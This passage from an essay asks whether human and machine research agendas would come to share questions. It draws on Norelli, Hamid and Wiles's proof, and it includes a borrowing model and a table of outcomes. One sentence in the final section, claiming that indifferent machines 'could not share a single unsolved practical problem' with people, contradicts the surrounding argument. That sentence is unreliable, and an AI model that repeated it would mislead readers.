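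The story depends on the metahumans not having to explain themselves. People who controlled a research machine could tell it to spend half its time teaching. Norelli, who retells the story at the start of his thesis, wants to build machines that can teach. He had written a program that taught itself the board game Othello well enough to challenge a former world champion, but it couldn't communicate what it had learned. He concludes that explaining discoveries is part of being a scientist, and calls science "the art of explaining nature to humans". On that definition, research that no person could ever follow wouldn't count as science, though machines might still do it.

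In *Science with ASI*, Hamid argues that people would want to understand the world even if something else had already answered their questions. He imagines an oracle that tells us only that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true. Most mathematicians would still want to know why. If the oracle then gave us a clear proof using entirely new branches of mathematics, Hamid thinks we would immediately have a huge number of questions about those branches.

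His precedent is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. Wiles proved the theorem by proving a result about a large class of elliptic curves, which are curves given by certain cubic equations. The proof raised the question of whether the result held for the remaining elliptic curves, and Richard Taylor and three colleagues later showed that it did.

A machine that could produce the first proof could probably answer the follow-up questions too, perhaps before anyone had finished reading it. Taylor had no such competitor. Hamid's argument is stronger as a claim about understanding, because nobody can understand a proof on another person's behalf. A thousand people may each want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and one person's success doesn't satisfy the others. But this makes human science look more like education. A student who works through Euclid asks Euclid's questions,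 but we don't usually call that research.

### Taking up the machines' questions

If people read machine research, the two agendas would move closer together. They would find questions that they would never have reached alone, and some would start working on them. Mathematicians did something like this in 2026, when they used ideas from the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture to settle another problem within a week.

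Even moderate borrowing adds up. Suppose people are working on 1,000 questions, none of which any machine has asked. Each year they finish or abandon a fifth of their questions and replace them, taking half of the replacements from machine papers. If they drop borrowed questions as quickly as the others, the shared part of the human agenda grows as follows:

| Years | Share of human questions that machines have also asked |
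|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 45% |
| Long run | 50% |

Neither side has changed its standards for a good question, and 500 shared questions would still be only 0.05% of the million on a machine agenda.

People can borrow only what they have time to understand. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks science and technology are already starting to advance faster than people can make sense of them. He quotes Physical Superintelligence, a company whose AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. The company then "set the system to work on related open problems". As Hamid would expect, the machine's answer led people to new questions, but they gave those questions to the machine.

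### Which conditions lead to which outcome

These influences can combine in many ways. The main routes to each outcome are:

| Outcome | Who directs the machines | Machine time | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines pursue all the human questions | People, or machines that want people to have the answers | Plentiful | Continue their own research |
| Most human questions come from machines | Anyone, if the machines publish readable work | Scarce or plentiful | Read it and take up its questions |
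| Partial overlap | People direct some machines but not others | Scarce in some fields | Specialise in some fields and borrow in others |
| No shared questions, despite shared interests | Anyone who wants to avoid duplicated work | Scarce | Work only on what the machines leave |
| No shared questions, because machines are indifferent | Machines with no interest in human questions | Scarce or plentiful | Neither repeat nor borrow the machines' questions |

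The first outcome also requires machines to be able to ask every question people ask, including any that depend on having experiences. It is most likely to last if machines answer questions slowly enough that people are still working on them.

Almost any mixture of these conditions produces partial overlap. A machine that ignored everything people cared about could still share their interest in a cheap fusion reactor. Even if people controlled every machine, they might keep some fields for themselves because machine time was expensive.

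It is much harder for the two agendas to have no questions in common. Even indifferent machines could not share a single unsolved practical problem with people. Suppose the human agenda has 1,000 questions, and each has only a 1% chance of also being on the machine agenda. If those chances are independent, the probability that the agendas share no questions is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

The chances might not be independent, though, because one decision could remove every shared question at once. The people who control the machines could order them to stay out of any field where humans still work. Some mathematicians already object to companies testing closed models on hard open problems. If governments enforced that objection as a general rule, the two agendas could become completely separate.
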